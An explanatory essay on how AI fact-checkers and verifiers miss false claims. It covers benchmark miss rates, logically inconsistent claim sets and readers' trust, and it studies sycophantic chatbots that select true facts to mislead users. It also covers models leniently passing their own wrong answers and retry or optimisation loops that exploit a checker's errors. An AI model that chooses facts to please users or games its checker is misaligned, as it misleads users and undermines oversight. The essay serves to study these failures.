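> 1 − (1 − πβ)³⁰ = 1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%.

The chance that at least one false claim goes unflagged is 18% for a text of 10 claims and 87% for a text of 100. To lower it to 5% for a text of 30 claims, the developers would have to cut the miss rate from 20% to about 1.7%.

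That calculation applies to a filter that removes flagged claims and displays the rest. A reader might instead trust only texts with no flags. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, fewer than 2% of 30-claim texts have no flags, and half of those still contain a false claim.

*Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) describes an early method that combines scores instead of flags. A language model estimates the probability that each claim in a summary is correct, and the product of these probabilities is the summary's score. The method assumes "for simplicity" that the claims are independent. Thirty claims that are each 98% likely to be correct give a product of 0.55, so a fixed threshold on the product penalises long texts. A rule that checks each claim separately would flag none of them, because each has a falsity score of only 0.02.

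On a test where half of the summaries contained a planted error, the product rule was right 76.2% of the time with GPT-4, barely better than asking GPT-4 to reason about the whole summary (75.5%). Splitting helped the weaker ChatGPT of the time more, raising its accuracy from 61.2% to 71.2%. George and Stuhlmüller also read about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts on summaries of academic papers. They agreed with every "supported" verdict and with 66% of the "unsupported" ones.

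That result supports relying on missing flags, but the sample is small. If 50 of the verdicts were "supported" and all 50 were right, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%. At that rate, 84% of texts with 30 passed claims would contain an error.

Errors in real texts aren't independent. If an assistant looks up the wrong clinic, most of its answer will be wrong, and if the checker reads the same wrong page, it will miss most of the errors. The expected number of false claims that get through is still 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 per text, but dependence changes how they are spread across texts. The share of texts with at least one missed false claim could range from 2%, if misses always came 30 at a time, to 60%, if no text had more than one.

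In a more realistic, intermediate case, 30% of the claims are false in one text out of three, and the other texts have no false claims. The overall base rate is still 10%, but about 28% of texts contain a missed falsehood instead of 45%. Those texts contain about two missed falsehoods on average.

The product rule also fails when claims depend on each other. If two claims restate the same fact and each is 90% likely to be correct, the rule gives 0.81, but the chance that both are correct is 0.9. The product can also be too high, because some claims can't all be true, however likely each one is.

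### Claims that cannot all be true

Suppose the clinic has three nurses, and each works either the morning shift or the afternoon shift. The assistant writes:

- Ana and Ben work different shifts.
- Ben and Cara work different shifts.
- Ana and Cara work different shifts.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't be, because there are only two shifts and two of the nurses have to share one. This is a version of an example in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) that uses three yes-or-no variables.

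If the context includes the staff rota, at least one of the claims is false relative to it, and a faithful oracle flags that claim. If the context establishes only that each nurse works one of the two shifts, it doesn't contradict any of the three claims individually. A checker using the lenient rule then passes all three without making a mistake, even though the text as a whole is certainly false.

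The strict rule prevents this if "supported" means that a claim follows from the evidence and the evidence is consistent, because claims that follow from consistent evidence can all be true together. The rule can fail when the evidence conflicts, for example when an old rota supports one claim and a new rota supports another. It can also fail when support is a matter of degree. If the evidence shows that two of the three claims are true but not which two, a calibrated checker gives each a falsity score of 0.33, and all three pass at a threshold of 0.5.

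Comparing the claims in pairs doesn't solve the problem. He and colleagues prove that for any N of 3 or more, there is a set of N(N − 1)/2 claims in which every pair is compatible but the whole set is impossible. In the clinic example, there would be N nurses, N − 1 shifts, and a claim for each pair of nurses that they work different shifts. Comparing larger groups of claims can fail too. With four nurses and three shifts, there are six claims, and any five of them can be true together, but not all six.

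A checker therefore has to consider the whole set. He and colleagues imagine a consistency oracle, which takes any group of claims and answers whether they can all be true. A single question about the full set reveals whether there is a conflict, but finding it takes more. Suppose exactly one conflict, made up of k claims, hides among N claims. The number of places it could be is the number of ways to choose k claims from N, and in the worst case a yes-or-no answer eliminates no more than half of them. So any method that always finds the conflict sometimes needs at least

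> log₂ (number of ways to choose k claims from N)

questions. For three claims among 30, there are 4,060 possibilities, so the minimum is 12 questions. Checking all the pairs would take 435 questions and could still miss the conflict.

An existing algorithm, QuickXplain, comes close to this minimum. The number of questions it needs grows in proportion to k log N. It repeatedly halves the set and tests the halves. If the conflict spans both, it keeps one half as background while it narrows down the other. QXR, a repair method by He and colleagues, uses QuickXplain to find conflicts, deletes a claim from each and checks again. If this takes I rounds over m groups of claims, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to I × m × k log N. Finding the smallest set of deletions is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, so QXR finds a good approximation instead.

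With a perfect oracle, the claims that QXR keeps are consistent. In practice, the oracle is a language model that sometimes answers wrongly, so the guarantee covers only the conflicts the model found.

The researchers tested QXR on sets of around 30 claims with planted contradictions, and compared it with asking a model directly for the largest consistent subset. On claims from VitaminC, a dataset based on Wikipedia edits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 62% of the good claims when asked directly and 96% with QXR, but the share of bad claims among those it kept rose from 0.3% to 2.5%. On conflicting search results, QXR raised the share of good passages kept from 81% to 85%, but the share of bad passages among those kept rose from 4% to 11%.

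He and colleagues want to keep as much good information as possible, and by that standard QXR usually does better. A reader who relies on missing flags might prefer the cruder method, which throws out more. This isn't true of every model, though. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked directly on VitaminC, 35% of the claims it kept were bad, and QXR cut this to 1.5%. The planted contradictions in VitaminC were all between two claims, so these results don't measure how well a model spots a three-way conflict like the one between the nurses' shifts.

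### True claims that mislead

A text can mislead even if all its claims are true and compatible. Suppose a new patient asks about the clinic and the assistant answers, "It opens at 9 on Tuesday and has plenty of parking", without mentioning that the clinic has stopped taking new patients. The checker has nothing to flag, because it scores only the claims in the text.

Measuring omissions requires a list of the facts a text should include, which *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* has for its Formula 1 data. The 46% coverage mentioned earlier was for xAI's Grok 4.3 answering in Portuguese, where 89% of its claims had support. In English, the same model covered 84% of the relevant facts and had the best combined score of the leading models, so how much a model omits can vary greatly between languages.

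When the prompt told five models to state every fact the data supported, average coverage in English fell from 60% to 47%, and Grok's fell from 84% to 27%. Part of this unexpected drop could be a scoring problem. The paper reports that failed extractions had earlier pushed some coverage scores to zero and reversed a ranking, until a second round of scoring corrected it. On weather forecasts, the model with the highest share of supported claims again wasn't the most complete, but the effect was milder because a forecast has few facts to omit.

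Omission does more harm when somebody chooses the facts to please the reader. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model a conversation between a chatbot and a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. The topic is a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe, and she starts out 50% sure of each. There are 100 rounds, which all work in the same way:

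1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, there is a 70% chance that this is the opinion she states.
2. The chatbot draws two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the right answer and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot tells her one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A sycophantic one, which tries to please her, picks whichever fact best supports the opinion she has just stated.
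4. She updates her belief.

In one version, the chatbot can also invent facts, but in the factual version it can only choose which true facts to tell the user, so a faithful oracle would pass everything it tells her. The sycophancy rate is the share of rounds in which the chatbot chooses facts to please her.

True facts can mislead her if she assumes that the chatbot picks them at random. Each fact then multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, so twelve more misleading facts than accurate ones make her over 99% sure of the wrong answer. An impartial chatbot gives her a misleading fact 40% of the time. A chatbot that always tries to please her chooses between two facts. After she states the wrong opinion, it gives her a misleading fact 64% of the time, since only one of the two needs to be misleading. After she states the right opinion, it does so 16% of the time. Once she is more than about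 71% sure of the wrong answer, she hears more misleading facts than accurate ones on average and tends to become even surer.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer. Spirals were less common with the factual chatbot than with one that could invent facts. But they still became more frequent with the factual chatbot as its sycophancy rate rose, and at a rate of 0.1 they were already significantly more frequent than with an impartial chatbot.

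This user reasons perfectly but from a false assumption, so the term "ideal Bayesian" slightly overstates how rational she is. A second user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is during the conversation. She fell into spirals less often, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot once the rate reached 0.2. The factual chatbot misled her more often than the one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that carefully selecting facts is harder to detect than inventing them.

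Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often this can happen to the second user. If she starts at 50% and has the right model of the chatbot, she will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most one in 99 conversations, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible. No such limit applies to the first user. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very small increase matters when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

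The simulation is evidence of how people can be misled, but not of how often they are. The researchers chose the numbers for plausibility, and neither simulated user looks anything up. One fact from a source the chatbot didn't choose would help a user more than another true fact from the chatbot, but a claim checker would pass both.

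## How often present checkers miss false claims, and what readers do with their verdicts

A faithful oracle has a miss rate of zero. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) measured how far five real checkers are from that. They used LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven datasets in which people have marked whether a document fully supports each claim. They counted the four parts of one dataset separately, so they report results for fourteen datasets.

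Two of the checkers were general OpenAI models from January 2024, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other three were small models from 2024 in the MiniCheck family, which researchers had trained specifically for checking. All five used a threshold of 0.5 and the strict rule, so "false" here means that the document doesn't fully support the claim. These are some of the results for the two best checkers:

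| Claims | GPT-4 Turbo: misses | GPT-4 Turbo: false alarms | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B: misses | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCheck-GPT (ChatGPT's answers) | 15% | 26% | 9% | 35% |
| Reveal (steps in models' reasoning) | 16% | 8% | 15% | 6% |
| WiCE (Wikipedia sentences by people) | 26% | 15% | 14% | 16% |
| ClaimVerify (AI search engines' answers) | 47% | 7% | 36% | 10% |
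| ExpertQA (answers to experts' questions) | 47% | 32% | 33% | 47% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum (summaries of interviews) | 59% | 4% | 48% | 8% |
| AggreFact-CNN (older models' news summaries) | 71% | 2% | 70% | 6% |
| **Average of all fourteen** | **34%** | **12%** | **31%** | **16%** |

None of the five checkers was close to faithful on any dataset. The lowest miss rate was 8.8%, for a MiniCheck model on FactCheck-GPT, where it also flagged 40% of the supported claims. GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old by late 2026, so newer models may well miss fewer false claims. They will probably change the averages more than the spread between datasets.

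Balanced accuracy, the usual leaderboard score, hides much of this because it averages the share of supported claims that pass and the share of unsupported claims that get a flag. The two checkers in the table both score about 77%. On ExpertQA they both score about 60%, but GPT-4 Turbo misses more unsupported claims and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B raises more false alarms. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B is therefore better for somebody who relies on missing flags, while GPT-4 Turbo might be better for somebody who has to review every flag.

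The two checkers also tend to flag different claims. On five of the fourteen datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. An operator could run both and act on a flag from either one, which would reduce misses but increase false alarms.

### False claims that look like the source

Checkers seem to make some of their errors because they rely on wording shared between the claim and the document. Godbole and Jia measured this overlap by counting how many of a claim's pairs of neighbouring words also appear in the document. Among the summaries and long answers with the most overlap, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims. They also tended to flag supported claims that used different words from the document.

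The clinic's notice reads "open 9 to 17, Monday to Friday". The claim "open 9 to 17, Monday to Saturday" shares five of its six word pairs with the notice, but the notice doesn't support it. The notice does support the claim "patients can come in at noon on Wednesday", which shares no word pairs with it. A checker that relied on word-pair overlap would get both wrong. The first mistake is more worrying for a reader, because an assistant that copies a sentence but gets one detail wrong produces this sort of claim.

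An opponent could exploit the same weakness. Godbole and Jia cite Ramprasad and Wallace, who found that people could game such checkers by editing claims without changing their meaning.

### What was left among the unflagged claims

A lower miss rate doesn't always mean that unflagged claims are more likely to be supported. GPT-4 Turbo had its lowest miss rate on FactCheck-GPT, but annotators had found 83% of the claims there unsupported. Based on the published rates, about 48% of the claims it left unflagged were unsupported. On AggreFact-CNN, it missed 71% of the bad summaries, but at least 80% of the summaries it left unflagged were sound because only 4% to 18% of each summarising model's output was bad.

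Checkers do worse on whole texts than on single claims. In TofuEval-MediaSum, 49% of one model's summaries contained at least one unsupported sentence, but GPT-4 Turbo flagged something in only 19%. So at least 30 in every 100 summaries had an unsupported sentence but no flag, which is at least 37% of the unflagged summaries.

### Estimating a model's error rate from its flags

Developers often care more about how many claims are false than about which ones are. The obvious estimate is the share of claims that a checker flags, but this can be far from the true share. In the Reveal dataset, annotators found that 76.2% of the statements from GPT-3 (a version from November 2022) lacked support. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 63.0% of the same statements, which makes GPT-3 look better than it was.

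Checkers can also overestimate how many sentences are unsupported. Llama 2 70B, a model from July 2023, answered a set of web-search questions, and annotators found 3.6% of its sentences unsupported. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 21.0% of them.

To see why, write q for the share of claims that get a flag. It consists of the false claims that the checker catches and the true ones that it flags by mistake:

> q = π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α.

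A checker's flag rate matches the share of claims that are false only if it misses as many false claims as it wrongly flags true ones. On Reveal, GPT-4 Turbo missed 16.1% of false claims and wrongly flagged 7.5% of true ones. At those rates, the errors would cancel out when about 32% of claims are false. The flag rate would make a model with a higher share of false claims look too good and one with a lower share look too bad.

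Anyone who knows α and β can undo the bias by solving the equation for π:

> π = (q − α) / (1 − α − β).

Suppose a checker with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20% flags 12.5% of claims. Then the share of claims that are false is π = (0.125 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.20) = 0.075 / 0.75, or 10%. In a set of 1,000 claims, the checker would flag 80 of the 100 false ones and 45 of the 900 true ones, for a total of 125 flags.

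For the GPT-3 statements, the formula turns 63.0% into 72.6%, which is much closer to the annotators' 76.2%. (This is a favourable case, because the two error rates come from a dataset that includes those same statements.)

### When the correction fails

The formula fails when α + β = 1, because it then divides by zero. A checker with these error rates flags true and false claims at the same rate, so its flag rate contains no information about π. The formula can also return impossible values. If the checker in the example flagged only 3% of a batch, the estimate would be −2.7%, which analysts normally replace with zero.

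When few claims are false, small errors in α greatly change the estimated base rate. If the true false-alarm rate in the example were 8% instead of 5%, the same 12.5% flag rate would imply a base rate of 6% instead of 10%. If it were 2%, the implied base rate would be 13%. An error in β has less effect here, since raising β from 20% to 30% raises the estimate only from 10% to 11.5%.

A bigger problem is that α and β can change with the model whose claims are under review. In ExpertQA, annotators found 27.4% of GPT-4's claims unsupported, while the checker, GPT-4 Turbo, flagged 62.1%. Even if it caught every unsupported claim, it must have flagged at least 48% of the supported ones. For another system, in which GPT-4 read Google results before answering, annotators found 11.7% of the claims unsupported and the checker flagged 8.7%. Even if every one of those flags was wrong, its false-alarm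 rate was below 10%. The checker's false-alarm rate was therefore more than four times as high for one system as for the other, on the same kind of question, so no single value of α would correct both.

Godbole and Jia tested the correction with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on the four-part RAGTruth dataset. They measured α and β on one model's labelled claims and used them to correct the flag rates of five other models. On the web-search questions, this reduced the average error in the estimates from 14.4 to 7.2 percentage points. On the other three parts, it made the estimates worse. For summaries of news articles, the average error rose from 3.9 to 15.3 points.

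The worst results came from measuring the rates on a very accurate model. Only 0.8% of the claims in GPT-3.5 Turbo's news summaries were unsupported, or eight in a thousand. If a checker misses seven of those eight, the estimated miss rate is 88%, and the denominator of the formula is close to zero. Rates measured on this model gave an average error of 65.6 points for the others. With rates from Mistral 7B, which had 13.5% unsupported claims, the average error was only 1.8 points. Godbole and Jia therefore advise against using the best model to measure the rates. In their tests, tuning the threshold on labelled claims was the more reliable remedy.

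### Wrong and ambiguous labels

All these rates depend on the annotators' labels being correct. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for mistakes in the labels. They collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including all the LLM-AggreFact datasets, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. They tested 13 checkers dating from May 2024 to February 2025: MiniCheck-7B and 12 general models, including GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

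Reading every example would have taken too long, so the researchers used models to find suspicious ones. Four models judged each claim, and when at least one disagreed with the human label, three model judges assessed its reasoning. All three judges accepted the reasoning in 344 examples, and two of the researchers read each of these. They concluded that 117 labels were wrong and 159 examples were ambiguous. The model was clearly wrong in only the remaining 68.

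In the whole collection, 6.7% of examples had a wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. Seo and colleagues warn that these shares don't apply to the original benchmarks, because they had already filtered out about 45% of the examples and balanced the labels.

Some of the ambiguity was hard to avoid. For example, it is unclear whether a document that gives a figure of 1,000.3 supports a claim that gives 1,000. In another case, the claim used "Red Devils" and the document used "United". The model treated both as names for Manchester United, but an annotator who didn't follow football might not. Two strong models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave the same verdict on 85% of the clear examples but only 69% of the ambiguous ones.

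Cleaning the data raised all nine models' scores and changed their rankings. MiniCheck-7B fell from second to fifth, and o1 rose from third to second. Seo and colleagues scored the models by macro F1, so these results don't show which model's missing flags deserve more trust.

The cleaning method also favours the models. A label could change only if a model disagreed with it, so mistakes shared by the annotators and all four models stayed in the data. Most models scored far below chance on the ambiguous examples, and the same selection explains much of this. An example could enter that group only if at least one of the four models had rejected its label, and other models often make similar judgements. Seo and colleagues suggest that benchmarks follow different rules for ambiguous cases, which may also be true.

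### What a miss rate means when labels are wrong

Label errors can make a good checker appear to miss many false claims. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 claims are false, and annotators mislabel 5% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. They label 95 false claims and 45 true claims as false, 140 in all. A perfect checker passes the 45 true claims, so its miss rate measured against the labels is 45 out of 140, or 32%.

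Bad labels may account for some of the 71% of bad summaries that GPT-4 Turbo seemed to miss in AggreFact-CNN. Seo and colleagues drew a sample from that dataset with 47 examples labelled unsupported, and they changed roughly 15 of those labels to "supported". Under the original labels, a perfect checker would have appeared to miss about a third of the 47. Godbole and Jia used a different sample, so this evidence about the 71% is indirect.

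The opposite error is more dangerous for anyone who relies on a missing flag. In the 1,000-claim example, annotators accept five of the false claims. If the checker accepts the same five, the test counts them as correct passes. A checker could therefore have a measured miss rate of zero and a real one of 5%. This is most likely when the same kinds of false claims mislead both people and checkers, such as claims that closely copy the source, or when another language model supplied the labels.

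Professional fact-checkers don't provide a much firmer standard for social media posts. *Fact-check?* (2026) describes a study by Renault and colleagues in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. They agreed with each other 59.3% of the time, and Grok-3, a model from February 2025, agreed with a fact-checker almost as often, 57.9% of the time. That figure doesn't show how many false posts Grok-3 accepted, and it isn't clear how one would count them when the fact-checkers disagree so often.

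### News claims without a supplied document

People who ask a chatbot whether a news story is true often give it nothing to compare the story with, so the model has to rely on its memory or on a search. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (Yao, Sun and Xue, 2025) tested this with 92 stories that GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM-4 had written on request. Every story contained something false, from an impossible event to a wrong date. GPT-4o (August 2024 version), GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) and GLM-4 (May 2024) judged the stories.

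GPT-4o wrongly accepted 9 of its own 47 stories and 2 of GLM-4's 45. GLM-4 wrongly accepted 10 of its own and 8 of GPT-4o's. The numbers are small, but they fit Răduță and colleagues' concern that a judge may be too lenient toward text from a program like itself.

The researchers then split the stories by hand into 1,337 claims, some true and some false. The models did better on the true claims than on the false ones. Yao and colleagues suspect this is because true claims are better represented in the training data. Many of the false claims were also close to the truth. For example, one gave the date of the 2024 Australian Open women's final as 20 January instead of 27 January.

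When GPT-4 received Google results for each claim, it gave more correct verdicts but also more incorrect ones. It tended to give a verdict even when the search had found nothing. Better evidence may help. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* summarises a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims, and its title gives the main result.

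### More recent models

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, with live web search. They built two versions of a fact-checking chatbot, one limited to left-leaning news sources and the other to right-leaning ones, and ran each in two studies. The table gives the share of political headlines with a correct verdict:

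| Chatbot | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning sources | 90–91% | 88–91% |
| Right-leaning sources | 85–91% | 80–86% |

These chatbots judged true headlines about as well as false ones, or slightly worse, so the advantage for true claims that Yao and colleagues found doesn't always hold. The miss rate was at most 15%, and probably lower, because the remaining verdicts include "unverifiable" as well as "true". But the test was fairly easy. The false headlines came from fact-checking sites such as Snopes, and the chatbots were told to cite such sites where possible, so they could often find an existing answer.

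Since February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has run a harder test. Its reporters question several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims just before publishing their own articles on them. Full Fact reports multiple errors, including footage wrongly placed in Iran or Israel, and warns against relying on the models, especially for breaking news.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) was more positive than Full Fact, reporting that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". NPR and the company NewsGuard asked popular chatbots 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted, which first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. Timing may explain some of the difference, because NewsGuard already had fact checks of these stories, while Full Fact asked its questions before its own answers were online. A missing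 flag probably deserves less trust on a story from this morning than on one from last month.

### A checker that was mostly right and didn't help

Many people now consult such checkers. *Fact-check?* reports that Renault and colleagues counted 1,555,275 English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity to check posts on X between February and September 2025. Whether these checks leave people better informed depends on what they do with the answers.

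DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (PNAS, 2024) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 2,159 Americans, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. Everyone saw the same 40 political headlines, 20 true and 20 false. Half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the other half said whether they would share it. Within each half, some saw only the headlines, some also saw fact checks by people, some also saw ChatGPT's assessment every time, and some could click to reveal it.

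The assessments came from ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from late 2022 and had no web search:

| | Called true | Unsure | Called false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 true headlines** | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| **20 false headlines** | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT's missing flags were fairly reliable. If only "false" counts as a flag, 16 of the 18 headlines it didn't flag were true. If "unsure" also counts, it flagged every false headline, but also 17 of the 20 true ones.

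The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones. A reader who believed every headline except those that ChatGPT called false would have had a discernment of 80% − 10%, or 70 percentage points. Real readers didn't use the assessments this way. Compared with people who saw no fact checks, discernment was 4.5 points lower among those who always saw ChatGPT's assessments and 0.3 points lower among those who could choose whether to see them. Neither difference was statistically significant. Human fact checks raised discernment by 18 points.

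DeVerna and colleagues then broke down the results by verdict. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in it was 12.8 points lower than without the assessment. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief was 9.1 points higher, perhaps because people took phrases like "it is possible that" as mild support. This second result rests on only two headlines, and the analysis wasn't part of the registered plan, so it suggests a possible risk but doesn't establish an effect.

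People who chose to see the assessments were also more likely to believe false headlines, even ones that ChatGPT had correctly labeled false. The assessments may not have caused this, because people may have chosen to see them more often for headlines they already found plausible.

### A better checker, and readers who follow it when it is wrong

The GPT-5.1 experiments had a more encouraging result. He, Horne and Nevo had 705 Americans rate their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, discuss each headline with a chatbot, and then rate it again. In the first study people used both chatbots, and in the second they chose one. These are the average changes in trust:

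| Headline and verdict | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Correct verdicts shifted people's trust in headlines in the right direction, even when the chatbot's politics differed from their own. But a mistaken "false" reduced trust in a true headline by at least as much as a correct "false" reduced trust in a false one. People were somewhat more resistant to misses, since a mistaken "true" raised trust in a false headline by less than half as much as a correct "true" raised trust in a true one.

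On these figures, and ignoring "unverifiable" verdicts, the chatbot in the first study would reduce average trust in false headlines if it caught more than about 37% of them. It caught far more than that. But someone who asks about a false headline that the chatbot misses ends up trusting that headline more than before.

No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change could come from being asked again. The two experiments also leave open whether an inconclusive answer makes people more likely to believe a false headline. ChatGPT's uncertainty was associated with more belief in the earlier experiment, while "unverifiable" was associated with less trust in both of the newer studies. The wording may matter, since a plain label of "unverifiable" sounds more like a warning than a paragraph about what is possible does.

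He, Horne and Nevo suggest several reasons why their chatbots helped and ChatGPT didn't. Theirs could search the web and had instructions for fact-checking, the headlines were all recent, and people could ask questions instead of looking at screenshots. The ability to confirm true headlines probably also mattered, since ChatGPT 3.5 confirmed only 3 out of 20. In the earlier experiment, human fact checks improved discernment mainly by raising belief in true headlines by 15.6 points, and they hardly changed belief in false ones. If confirmation did matter, readers gain a good deal from an explicit "true", which a system that only displays flags doesn't give them.

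### How readers take a missing flag

In both experiments, the checker commented on every headline it was asked about. When a platform shows only warnings, people have to work out what a missing warning means. In a 2020 experiment cited by He, Horne and Nevo, Pennycook and colleagues attached warnings to some false headlines and found that people then judged the headlines without warnings to be more accurate. The researchers called this the implied truth effect.

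If readers know that a good checker has examined every headline, they can reasonably take a missing warning to mean that a headline is not false. This inference goes wrong when the checker has examined only some of the headlines. Suppose 100 of 1,000 headlines are false, and a checker with a miss rate of 20% examines a random tenth of them all. It sees about ten false headlines and catches eight, so about 92 of the 100 appear without a warning. The reader therefore faces a miss rate of about 92%, because the checker's 20% counts only the false headlines it examined.

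## What happens when outputs are selected or trained by the checker

Godbole and Jia measured miss rates on text that no checker had filtered. Many systems, however, use the checker's verdicts to decide which answers a reader sees or what a model learns. The text that remains has few of the errors that the checker catches, but it can still have many that the checker misses.

Suppose an assistant uses a deterministic checker and displays only the answers that the checker doesn't flag. Running the same checker again on the displayed answers will produce no flags. The checker therefore misses every false claim that readers see, whatever its miss rate on ordinary text.

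### Retrying until an answer passes

An assistant can respond to a flag by writing new answers until one passes. Suppose each answer is a single claim, the checker misses 5% of false claims and flags 5% of true ones, and its errors on different attempts are independent.

If a checker passes 5% of false answers and 95% of true ones, the share of accepted answers that are false depends on how many candidates are true. When half of the candidates are true, 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5% of all candidates are false and pass, and 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5% are true and pass, so 5% of the accepted answers are false. When the question is hard and only 1% of the candidates are true, 0.99 × 0.05 = 4.95% are false and pass, and 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.95% are true and pass, so 84% of the accepted answers are false.

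Further retries don't change this. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt ends in an accepted false answer, and *b* the chance that it ends in an accepted true one. The assistant reaches attempt *k* only if all the earlier attempts ended without an accepted answer, and the chance of that is (1 − *a* − *b*)^(*k* − 1). This factor multiplies *a* and *b* equally, so the ratio of false to true accepted answers is the same at every attempt. On the hard question, raising the limit from 10 attempts to 50 raises the chance of getting a true answer from 7% to 15%, but it also raises the chance of a false one from 38% to 80%.

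The filter does improve on showing the first candidate, because 16% of the accepted answers are true instead of 1%. Lu, Teehan and colleagues call this difference the verifier gain in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025). They estimate it from a single round of checking by subtracting the share of all answers that are right from the share of accepted answers that are right.

That estimate can be too optimistic when some questions are harder than others. Take 100 questions, of which 50 are like the easy one above and 50 are like the hard one:

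| Attempts allowed | Accepted answers | True | False | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 24 | 4 | 13% |
| 10 | 73 | 51 | 22 | 30% |
| 50 | 98 | 55 | 42 | 43% |

In the first round, the checker accepts mostly answers to easy questions. After that, the assistant retries the hard ones, where most of the answers that pass are false. Raising the number of attempts from 10 to 50 adds 4 true answers and about 21 false ones to those accepted.

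Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming tasks. Their checker was a short set of tests for each program, and they used a much longer set as a proxy for correctness. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, much faster for some models than others. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even ignoring the compute used. Weaker models also had more wrong programs accepted, so some of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however often they retried.

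(Papers on "verifiers", as checkers are called in this field, usually count accepting a wrong answer as a "false positive". That is a miss in the terms used here, and a "false negative" is a false alarm.)

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same trend in mathematics. Human experts reread accepted answers and found more errors among those from problems that had needed more attempts. Language models given the same task underestimated the errors.

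Trying each question once before retrying any can limit the damage. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) prove that this yields more right answers per attempt than persisting with one question, as long as the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to less than 1. Their measure doesn't penalize wrong answers that pass the checker, so it suits someone who can tolerate them.

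A program that uses the checker's feedback to improve its candidates can exploit the checker's errors faster than one that retries at random. *Auditing Discovery Claims* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied software that designs RNA molecules to fold into a given shape. The software could use a program that predicts folding, and according to that program's predictions, the software solved 43 of 60 tasks. Only one design passed all three of the prediction programs in the study. The strictness of requiring all three to agree doesn't fully explain the drop, because on the same 43 tasks, a predictor that the software had never used accepted 2 of its designs and 26 from a conventional solver. These results are all predictions rather than laboratory measurements, so the number of working designs is unknown.

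### Mistakes that the generator and checker share

The calculation above assumed that the checker misses 5% of the generator's false answers, as it does on average text. It will miss more if the checker and the generator have learned the same mistakes. Suppose one in five of the generator's false answers comes from a shared mistake, and the checker misses 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Its miss rate is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22%. If half of the candidates are true, 19% of the answers accepted after retrying are false, instead of 5%.

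The extreme case is a model that checks itself. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images, then judge their own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

To test whether this was just because the models accept almost anything, the researchers also had each model judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how hard each model's errors were to spot, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it. A model that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

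Hiding the original answer didn't solve the problem. When a model answered the same question again without seeing its first wrong answer, it repeated the error, or gave a compatible one, 79% of the time. This suggests that the model misreads the image the same way both times, more than that seeing the earlier answer influences it. After the researchers fed the verdicts back to the model over five rounds, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were wrong and accepted. At most 6% were corrected.

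Medical images are a hard case. In a smaller comparison by Jin and colleagues, the models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often on general image questions than on medical ones. A checker that is given a document should also share fewer of the generator's mistakes, because the document provides evidence that the generator may not have used. The two models can still make the same mistake when both rely on the same outdated information from training.

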